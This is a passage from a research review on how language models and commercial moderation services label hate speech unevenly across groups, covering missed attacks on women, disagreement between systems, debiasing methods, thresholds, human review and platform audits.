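A platform can avoid disagreement between annotators by having one language model label every post. But the model may treat an attack on one group more leniently than the same attack on another, and a different model may label both attacks differently. According to research summarised in *xList-Hate* (2026), people's biases in labelling hate speech reflect their backgrounds and group membership, while a model's reflect its training data and the goals its developers trained it to meet.

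### Missed attacks on women

In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the HateCheck sentences to four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label ("hateful" or "non-hateful"), a confidence score and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hateful sentences classified correctly and harmless sentences classified correctly.)

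The models differed more from each other on the 421 templates that HateCheck repeats for all seven groups. The table shows how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about women than the same sentences about the other six groups.

| Model | Hateful templates on which the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
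| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 9%, compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare how often groups are attacked would undercount attacks on women. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for immigrants than for other groups. No model had a clearly higher miss rate for any other group.

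The missed sentences were fairly direct. For example, Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but classified the same sentence as hateful when it named any of the other groups. When it missed a sentence, it also tended to miss versions with altered spelling, which suggests a consistent weakness rather than random errors.

Earlier models had this weakness too. The BERT classifier in the original HateCheck study did far worse on women than on any other group, and Wang and Song cite similar results for GPT-3.5. Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy of the four models but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap.

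### The reasons the models gave

The models often described an attack on women as a personal matter and the same attack on another group as hatred of that group.

| Template | Model | Reason for passing the sentence about women | Reason for flagging the sentence about trans people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really can't stand [group] like you." | Hy4 | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |
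| "So sick of being around [group] like you." | GLM | "personal frustration toward an individual" | "hostility and disgust toward trans people" |
| "I really am just going to murder that [person]." | GLM | "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual" | "explicit threat of violence targeting a trans person" |

Wang and Song searched for set phrases in the models' reasons to see how common this was. In 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, the reason for the sentence about women described the sentence as personal or as not targeting a group, while the reason for at least one matching sentence referred to a protected group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of DeepSeek's 16 missed templates and 4 of GLM's 6.

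Some of these distinctions are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, so it is hard to infer the motive behind a threat to "that woman". "That trans person" includes a trait the speaker could have left out. But this doesn't justify treating "Women are just so sickening" as acceptable, and "women like you" is no more personal than "trans people like you".

The stated reasons may also not be what caused the verdicts. The required format put the reason after the label, so a model may have written it to justify a verdict it had already given. Wang and Song cite earlier research showing that models' explanations often don't match how they reach their answers, and they treat the reasons only as a model's stated criteria.

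In their results, all four models labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although it names no group and is labelled non-hateful in HateCheck. GLM labelled the threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful because it targeted an individual. Applied consistently, that test would have made both sentences non-hateful.

All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the models had flagged abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups as hateful. Since they usually labeled personal abuse hateful, it is odd that several labeled attacks on women not hateful on the grounds that the attacks were personal.

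The models' reasons still matter if a platform shows them to moderators. A moderator who reads that a post expresses "personal dislike" may accept the verdict without considering whether the post attacks women. Sending uncertain cases to moderators would not solve the problem, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in those about other groups.

### What a definition changed

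Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition covers abuse aimed at protected groups, or at people for belonging to them, and lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and it barely changed for GLM. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with either being as large as about four points, so the definition may have helped a little. Both gaps remained clearly above zero. DeepSeek still did not flag the threat to murder "that woman", now on the grounds that the threat didn't target her for belonging to a protected group, although it flagged the same threat for the other six groups.

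Leaving a group out of the definition had a clearer effect on Hy4 than naming one. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. When given it, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught without it, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant change. This is partly due to an inconsistency in HateCheck, which treats immigrants as a protected group in its sentences but doesn't name them in its definition.

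### Why most gaps in false positives shrank

When Wang and Song compared identical wording, the gaps for hateful sentences remained, but most of the gaps for harmless sentences disappeared because they came largely from HateCheck's uneven coverage of reclaimed slurs. Of the 132 templates that don't cover all seven groups, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test harmless words that look or sound like slurs. On the 96 harmless templates that cover all seven groups, GLM's remaining excess for Black people amounts to only three or four templates.

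MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it, but these errors were spread evenly across the groups. In its explanations, the model identified the words as a quotation but treated them as grounds for flagging the sentence anyway. The same error rate can still affect groups unequally on a real platform, because groups that people attack more often probably attract more counterspeech.

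### How far systems differ from one another

A group's protection also depends on which system a platform uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted the names of 125 groups into the same 7,668 hateful sentences and had seven systems score them. Newer versions have since replaced most of these systems. The sentences began with "All" or "Some", and most ended with a call to harm or exclude the group. The table shows six systems' average scores for two of the groups.

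| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because Perspective rates toxicity, whereas Mistral's service reports its confidence that a text breaks a rule. But the services' decisions about what to flag probably differed too. OpenAI's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above 0.629. OpenAI's scores for attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.417 and varied widely, so its service probably left many of these attacks unflagged, while Mistral's left few.

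Many policies protect religion but not political outlook, so a lower score for attacks on "woke people" isn't necessarily a mistake. Across all seven systems, scores for attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender averaged between 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Scores varied more for education and interest groups, so the choice of system matters most for groups that policies don't clearly protect.

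Some differences are harder to defend, such as using different cutoffs for different groups. Fasching and Lelkes asked the general-purpose language models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and estimated the score at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". For Mistral Large, this was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so if it scored a sentence about each group at 0.45, it would tend to flag only the one about Christians.

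The systems also disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Which score is right depends partly on who is speaking. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it about 0.02. Such praise can endorse the group's views, though Fasching and Lelkes treat the high score as a false positive.

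The researchers' experiment shows how much the systems disagree, but not which one is closest to human judgment. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions.

#### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 on texts that people had already labelled. The table gives results for Civil Comments, a collection of forum comments, and for the posts from *Social Bias Frames*, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it. Half of each test set was hateful or toxic.

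| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | Social Bias Frames: harmless flagged | Social Bias Frames: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Different thresholds would have prevented some of these errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often ranked texts better than they classified them.

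In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in the ToxiGen dataset. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

To find out why the services failed, the researchers estimated how much each word had contributed to a score and reviewed about 2,000 errors by hand. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 15–27% of the false positives for four services, but only 6% for Perspective. Among the missed texts, 8–15% referred to a group by an unusual name or a paraphrase. The reviewers also thought the dataset had mislabeled some of the texts counted as errors, including 13% of Perspective's false positives.

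#### Why women came out best in one study and worst in another

Overall, Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services were most accurate on texts about women, which seems to contradict Wang and Song. One reason is that the texts differed from group to group, so those about women may have been easier to classify. Another is that Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC, which measures how well a service ranks texts. A service can rank texts about women well and still miss many attacks because it scores them just below its threshold. The services also differed on ToxiGen, where four had their highest pinned AUC for women but OpenAI's had its lowest.

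To control for wording, Hartmann and colleagues also replaced terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding dominant group, such as "women" with "men", in about 35,000 sentences. Terms for gay people raised scores most, while terms for women raised them only slightly. Here women were compared with men, whereas Wang and Song compared women with six other groups that people often attack. A system could therefore score attacks on women higher than attacks on men but lower than attacks on Muslims.

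### OpenAI's moderation system since 2023

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) tested OpenAI's moderation system on 6,764 hostile sentences about each of dozens of groups, made by combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates. In January 2023, the system gave higher hate scores to sentences about women than to the same sentences about men, and higher scores still to sentences about disabled, Black, gay, transgender and Muslim people. It also scored attacks on liberals higher than attacks on conservatives, and attacks on Democrats higher than attacks on Republicans.

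The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that promotes economic choice and individual responsibility, published the study. Rozado argued that the system mostly favoured groups that the political left considers disadvantaged, but noted exceptions, such as low scores for attacks on elderly and poor people. A policy that protects religion but not party membership could justify scoring attacks on Muslims higher than attacks on Republicans. The gap between women and men is harder to justify, because a rule that protects people on the basis of sex covers both.

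The gaps were also small compared with the effect of the wording. Whether a sentence named women or men explained about 8% of the variation in its score, and whether it named Democrats or Republicans explained about 2%. Rozado used only hostile sentences, so his results don't measure false positives.

Later studies can't show whether each of these gaps has closed, because they tested newer versions with different sentences. In Hartmann and colleagues' identity-swap test, OpenAI's system was the least biased of the five. Fasching and Lelkes found that a later version still gave very different scores to the same attack on different groups, including Christians and "woke people".

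### Which models researchers have tested

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Wang and Song tested four recent models, but three were "Flash" models, a name companies usually give to faster and cheaper versions. Wang and Song call for tests of models developed in the West.

Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark indicates how widely smaller models can vary. It draws about 200 texts from each of seven safety datasets, and half of the texts are harmful.

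| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, while OLMo-2-7B passed more than half of the harmful texts, including an exclusionary statement without a slur. A platform that saw only their overall accuracy, 54% and 68%, couldn't tell which model would silence its users and which would expose them to abuse. Only one of the seven datasets, ToxiGen, consists of statements about groups, so the benchmark mainly measures how strict a model is in general.

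Smaller models can also treat groups unequally when asked to rewrite hateful posts without the hostility. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine older or smaller models on this task, and they sometimes refused, apparently because the posts were offensive. The share of refusals that involved posts about nationality was 1.63 times those posts' share of the whole dataset. For posts about gender and sex, the ratio was 0.81. This fits the idea that models react less strongly to attacks on women, but it is weak evidence because the posts differed from group to group.

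### Hostility to immigrants or criticism of policy?

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels on a harder task, distinguishing hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. The researchers collected comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties and selected 25,974 that seemed to concern immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these.

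In a pilot study, another group of workers had answered only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). The researchers therefore split the question in two. Annotators first said whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 answered the same two questions, and GPT-5.2 also answered a single-question version.

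| Source of labels | Share labelled anti-immigrant | Agreement with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 22.8% | |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% |

The table makes the single-question version look worse than it would on typical comments, because the researchers chose the 5,000 comments so that GPT-5.2 had flagged 40% of them when asked one question. On all 25,974 comments, it flagged 30.2% with one question and 21.8% with two.

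The human workers disagreed about what counted as anti-immigrant. In the main round of labelling, the strictest worker labelled 37% of comments anti-immigrant and the most lenient 16%, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.43. Qwen3.5 was about as strict as the strictest worker. Even when all the workers agreed that a comment was about immigrants, they could disagree about whether it was negative. For example, one comment said that the AfD, a party opposed to immigration, "is against criminal Ukrainians". Four of the six workers and GPT-5.2 labelled the comment as portraying immigrants negatively. The other two workers may have read it as a statement about criminals.

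An expert who hadn't seen the workers' labels judged 120 of the comments and agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3%, but with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. The expert's notes suggest two main causes. Qwen3.5 sometimes treated a vague comment as being about immigrants, and it sometimes treated support for a restrictive policy as contempt for the people affected.

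Asking two questions instead of one brought GPT-5.2 closer to the workers on some subjects. Its flagging rate for comments about welfare and economic competition fell from 29 percentage points above the workers' rate to less than one point above it. Both models still flagged far more comments about border control than the workers did, by 45 to 63 points depending on the model and prompt.

That gap may be due as much to the instructions as to the models. The second question listed demands for stricter borders as an example of negative portrayal, although the explanation of when to answer "yes" left them out. A model that flagged "We need to control our borders" could therefore have been following the question literally, while the workers relied on their own sense of the difference between policy and hostility. The workers didn't agree on that difference, either. Only 13 border comments had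 labels from several workers, and agreement on them was barely better than chance (an alpha of 0.06).

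## Which repairs work?

Developers can change a classifier's training examples or training method, and platforms can change how they use its output. A platform that rents a closed language model has only the last option because it can't retrain the model.

### Changing the training examples

Adding harmless sentences about gay people and other groups, as Dixon and colleagues did, helps only with terms on the developer's list. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a much longer list, with 1,419 English terms for race, nationality, religion, gender and sexuality and more than 13,000 variants. They used it to make identity-swapped examples, which are copies of a comment that name a different group but keep the original label. If the same sentence has the same label for many groups, the group's name no longer helps to predict the label.

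On template sentences, a classifier trained with examples in which identity terms were swapped had a higher AUC and more even results across groups than one trained with extra harmless text. But swapping the term can make a label wrong, as with "That's so gay". It is also hard to tell from a word list whether "black" means a colour or a race.

Klu and Sethi also tried penalising a model during training whenever removing or replacing an identity term changed its score. By their measure, this didn't reduce inconsistency overall. The share of comments whose verdict changed was 0.08 to 0.37 percentage points higher than for the original model, although it fell by up to 0.74 points when the terms referred to gay people.

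Neither repair corrects wrong labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared relabelling with two existing methods on 86,000 tweets from Founta's dataset.

One existing method trains the main classifier alongside a simple model that receives only suspect cues, such as swear words or the estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for whatever those cues predict, which pushes the main classifier to learn from other features. Researchers discard the simple model after training. The other method filters the training data. Its most successful version kept only the third of the tweets for which a model had the least confidence in the correct label.

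For relabelling, the researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | All tweets by African American authors flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged | F1 |
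|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.923 |
| Simple model for dialect cues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 0.923 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.926 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 0.916 |

Relabelling did best on dialect, but was only one point better than filtering. Its advantage is clearer in the gap between Black and white authors, which relabelling reduced from 5.4 to 3.7 points and filtering barely changed. Nobody had labelled those authors' tweets for toxicity, so some of the reduction could come from attacks that the classifier no longer caught.

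The new labels were synthetic, and when three of the researchers checked 50 of them, they agreed with 84% on average. Some of GPT-3's rewrites also removed swear words, so a real insult could become harmless. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English. They recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets instead.

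The existing methods had mixed results on individual words. Filtering reduced false positives on tweets that mention minorities from 10.2% to 6.3% without lowering overall accuracy. Applying the simple-model method to swear words reduced false positives on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but F1 on those tweets fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Since false positives had fallen, the classifier must have missed more of the toxic tweets.

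### Training a model to rely less on group names

Deleting identity terms altogether has a similar drawback, since "Get the Muslims out of my town" is hard to recognise as hate speech without the word "Muslims".

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to reduce a name's influence without deleting it. They trained BERT to minimise

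L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. The sum covers every identity term w in the text, and φ(w) is the term's importance. To estimate it, the researchers repeatedly replace the neighbouring words with other plausible ones and measure the average change in the hate score when they mask the term. The setting α controls how much weight the sum gets. If α is 0.1 and a term raises the score by 2, the added penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Halving the term's effect cuts the penalty to 0.1.

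Because φ(w) averages over many contexts, the penalty mainly reduces the effect that "Muslims" has on the model's output independently of the surrounding words. The model can still learn that combinations of "Muslims" with particular words are hateful.

The researchers tested this on posts from Gab and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned groups, which they assumed were harmless.

| Method | Articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Share of Gab flags that were correct |
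|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Identity terms deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

Deleting the terms more than halved the false positives on news articles but missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful Gab posts. The strong penalty avoided that loss, but more of its flags on Gab were wrong. The weak penalty improved every figure, though it left most of the false positives on articles. Results varied considerably between training runs. Deletion didn't reduce the share of hate caught on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, so the effect on detection of removing a word's influence depends on the data.

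#### Repairs without a word list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, developed a repair that doesn't require a list of identity terms. BERT represents each word as a weighted mixture of information from the whole sentence, and these weights are called attention. If the weights for "girl" fall almost entirely on "girl" itself, the model largely ignores the rest of the sentence. The researchers added a penalty for concentrated weights and applied it to every word.

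On English tweets about women, this raised BPSN AUC on template sentences from 0.67 to 0.75, so harmless sentences about women were less likely to outscore hateful ones. F1 on real tweets stayed at about 0.70. Kennedy's penalty did slightly better on the templates, at 0.77, but its F1 on real tweets was only 0.60. When the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the penalty's list, its AUC fell to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.44, so the penalty can perform much worse when its list omits the relevant group.

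The attention penalty was less successful elsewhere. In Italian, BPSN AUC rose only from 0.475 to 0.487, which is no better than random scoring. On a third dataset, F1 for hateful tweets reached 0.92, but 88% of the test tweets were hateful, so labeling every tweet hateful would have scored about 0.94.

Adversarial correction uses a second classifier, trained to identify the identity group from the main model's internal representation of a text. Training then adjusts that representation to make toxicity easier to predict and the group harder to identify. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, found that this left F1 for toxicity at 0.63 to 0.64, about the same as without correction.

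The researchers also trained models without any comments about religion and then tested them on such comments. Correcting for specific groups raised F1 on these comments from 0.57 to 0.58 or 0.59, but lowered it on other comments from 0.65 to between 0.62 and 0.64. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain differences this small. Masking words associated with groups did much worse, with an F1 of 0.55. However, the automatically generated list of 751 masked words included "world" and "Europe", so this wasn't a fair test of masking identity terms alone.

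All of these training experiments used BERT or a closely related model, so they mostly don't apply to platforms that now prompt large language models. A developer who fine-tunes an open guard model could still add a penalty or correct the training labels. A platform that prompts a closed model can do neither, but it can test the model with identity-swapped sentences.

### Giving a model a clearer policy

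Like gpt-oss-safeguard, several guard models can reason about a policy supplied with each text. *RSafe* (2025) comes with eighteen categories, which a user can replace without retraining the model. It writes out its reasoning before labelling a text safe or unsafe. *GSPR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve this kind of reasoning. It reports that its accuracy in naming the category violated is more than 45% higher than that of earlier guard models trained by reinforcement learning.

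*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that has two modes because reasoning takes time. One mode gives a quick verdict for a first check of every text. The other applies the supplied policy step by step and lists the categories violated, so that a person can review the decision.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies a policy from the social network Bluesky. The researchers give one guard model, Shieldstral, the whole policy and ask it ten separate questions, one for each kind of harm. A post is labeled safe if every score is below 0.5. Otherwise, it gets the label with the highest score. This lets a platform change a rule without collecting new training examples, but each post requires ten runs of the model.

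A model that cites the right rule may still apply it unevenly. With the definition Wang and Song supplied, Hy4 still missed 27 hateful sentences about women, and in 20 cases its stated reasons showed the same contrast with other groups as before.

Prompts can help with narrower problems. Explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt sharply reduced GPT-4's false positives on counterspeech. Adding definitions of reclaimed slurs helped some models but made others worse. A platform therefore needs to test each new prompt on both harmless posts and attacks, separately for each group.

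### Changing the threshold

A threshold should reflect how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a platform considers a missed attack λ times as bad as a wrongly flagged post. If a post has probability p of being hateful, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p and leaving it up has an expected cost of λp. The platform should flag it when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed attack is four times as bad, it is 0.2.

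This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Hu adjusted the confidence of each of six models, which made their scores several times better calibrated but left their verdicts unchanged. A single adjustment for all posts can also leave the scores for one group too high.

Separate thresholds can correct for that. In the earlier invented example, thresholds of 0.8 for comments about Muslims and 0.5 for comments about Christians would classify all sixteen comments correctly.

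However, the platform would have to identify the group in every post and decide what to do with posts that mention more than one. It would also have to explain why it removed a comment about Christians that scored 0.6 but kept one about Muslims that scored 0.75. And no threshold can fix a model that scores an attack on women lower than a harmless sentence about them, because any threshold that catches the attack also flags the harmless sentence.

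### Sending uncertain cases to people

A platform can automate the verdicts a model is confident about and send the rest to reviewers. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Wang and Song found that 84% of MiniMax's wrong verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Even if reviewers checked every verdict below 0.9 and never made a mistake, they would correct only 16% of the errors.

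Confidence scores were better at flagging likely errors for GLM and DeepSeek than for MiniMax. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time for GLM, 90% for DeepSeek and 78% for MiniMax.

Review can also widen the gap between groups. In this invented example, a model judges 1,000 posts about each of two groups, and reviewers correct every low-confidence error.

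| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 150 |
| Low-confidence errors, which reviewers correct | 80 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 120 |

Review reduces total errors from 250 to 140, but it makes them more unequal. A post about the second group was 1.5 times as likely as one about the first to get the wrong verdict before review, and is six times as likely afterwards.

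Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. They used five datasets of images and text to test what happens when a model leaves its least confident cases undecided. In a task that involved judging how the meanings of two sentences were related, answering only the most confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results, but from 77% to 95% for the group with the next worst.

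Jones and colleagues grouped comments from Civil Comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity. As the model left more comments undecided, accuracy for the worst group improved little and sometimes fell. The worst groups had an unusually large share of confident errors. When the researchers instead trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, leaving uncertain cases undecided helped all of them. That training requires group labels, which platforms may not have.

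Even when a model is equally confident in its errors about each group, as Wang and Song found, review might reduce those errors by the same proportion for each group without removing the disparity. If reviewers caught half of Hy4's misses, its miss rate would fall from about 9% to 4.5% for women and from 1% to 0.5% for other groups, so the rate for women would still be nine times as high.

Reviewing more posts helps some models much more than others. On Hu's benchmark, if reviewers checked the half of the texts that each model classified least confidently, the error rate on the rest would be 8% for Gemma-2-9B but 25% for OLMo-2-7B. Few large platforms could afford to review half of their posts, but they could have people check a random sample of the high-confidence classifications. This would reveal errors that reviewing only low-confidence posts would miss.

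### Consulting simulated community members

Gajewska and colleagues built a system in which a language model can get a second assessment of an ambiguous post. A "moderator" agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, first labels the post as hate speech, not hate speech or unsure, and decides whether a second assessment is needed. If it is, the system searches Wikipedia for information about the group concerned and uses the results to create a "community agent", another copy of the same model. The moderator then combines the two assessments.

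They compared it with ordinary prompts on their 600 ToxiGen texts, which concern Black people, Asian people, Jewish people, Muslims, women and LGBTQ people.

| Method | Hateful texts caught, average | Lowest group | Highest group | Harmless texts passed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 22% (Asian people) | 75% (Black people) | 98% |
| Prompt with examples | 51% | 40% (Asian people) | 82% (Black people) | 97% |
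| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 46% (Jewish people) | 82% (Black people) | 96% |
| Community agents | 75% | 68% (Asian people) | 80% (Black people) | 97% |

The researchers measured fairness by balanced accuracy, which averaged 0.86 with community agents and 0.77 with the best prompt. But balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a system treats groups equally, since a system that scored 0.95 for one group and 0.77 for another would also average 0.86. The results for each group are better evidence of fairness. The gap between the highest and lowest shares of hateful texts caught fell from 36 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning to 12 with community agents. With only about 50 hateful texts per group, each share has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

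The test of what the community agents contributed is less convincing. Without them, the moderator caught only 35% of hateful texts on average and none of those about LGBTQ people. With a plain prompt, the same model caught 43% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people, so the moderator's instructions seem to have made it worse at working alone. Comparing the full system with this moderator therefore exaggerates the benefit of consultation. The gain over step-by-step reasoning, from 59% to 75%, is a fairer estimate.

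No members of the six communities took part. Wikipedia can explain a historical allusion, but it can't show how members of a group today would judge a particular post. The system must also identify which group a post is about before it can create the right agent, and each consultation adds searches and model runs.

### When the definition is in dispute

One text the system missed was "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?" Gajewska and colleagues count this as an error because the question dismisses other struggles for equality. Someone else might consider it a poor argument about feminism that a platform should leave up. Changing the system to flag the sentence would improve its ToxiGen score, but it wouldn't show which judgment is right.

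Relabelling has the same limit. If the 16% disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' check held for all 954 changed labels, about 150 of them would be disputed. Asking speakers of the dialect would probably produce better labels, but they may disagree with each other too. A jury model lets an operator choose whose opinions count, but it gives no basis for that choice. A platform has to decide whether its own rule prohibits the sentence about voting before it can decide whether a model that allows the sentence needs repair.

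## Who bears the errors on real platforms, and what do platforms owe them?

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong classification affected nobody. On a live platform, a writer can lose readers or an account because of a false positive, and a false negative can leave people facing abuse. Platforms hold records of these decisions but publish little from them. Outsiders depend on occasional internal audits, user surveys and leaked documents, which differ greatly in what they can prove.

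### Twitter's audit of its own classifier

One of the few public measurements comes from Twitter. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that scored every tweet the company identified as English for "marginal abuse", meaning hostile posts that often stayed within Twitter's rules. Twitter stopped recommending high-scoring tweets to people who didn't follow the author, and used the scores to rank replies and to prompt some users to reconsider before posting, but it didn't delete tweets because of them. A wrongly flagged tweet could therefore reach fewer people without its author knowing why.

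To find the model's mistakes without collecting data on users' race or sexuality, the researchers compared its label for each tweet with the majority label from five annotators. They then trained a simple second model to predict, from a tweet's words, whether the first had wrongly flagged it. They examined the 350 words, out of 6,313, that most strongly predicted a false positive.

The words the model over-flagged included identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim", "Black", "white" and "deaf", as well as slurs that some groups reclaim. They also included "ass", which is common in African American English, and "racist" and "privileged", which may come from counterspeech. But the model also over-flagged ordinary political talk, since the list included "Republican", "Democrat" and "Palestine".

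Part of the cause was how Twitter chose its training examples. To find enough abuse, it picked tweets that the existing model scored highly or that users were likely to report. About 30% of these were abusive, compared with 2% of the tweets it sampled according to how often people viewed them. The existing model's scores therefore influenced the next model's training data, which contained too few harmless uses of the listed words.

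Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing identity terms, reclaimed slurs and some other words. The gap in BPSN AUC between the highest- and lowest-scoring words fell from 0.317 to 0.264, but the standard deviation across words barely changed (0.063 to 0.062). Results got worse for some words, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

The audit also treats the annotators' majority label as correct. In the test data, annotators labelled 671 of 1,001 tweets containing "racist" as abusive. The share would probably be lower in ordinary tweets, because the sample favoured high-scoring ones. If some of the 671 came from people objecting to racism, the audit would count flagging them as correct. It also can't show how often the model wrongly flagged tweets by gay or Black users, because it sorted tweets by their words, not their authors.

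### What users say platforms removed

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. In the survey, 29% said this had happened to their content and 12% said it had happened to their account.

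| Groups compared | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trans people and cisgender people | 46% and 26% | 19% and 10% |
| Conservatives and moderates | 34% and 25% | 21% and 10% |
| Black people and white people | No significant difference | 16% and 10% |

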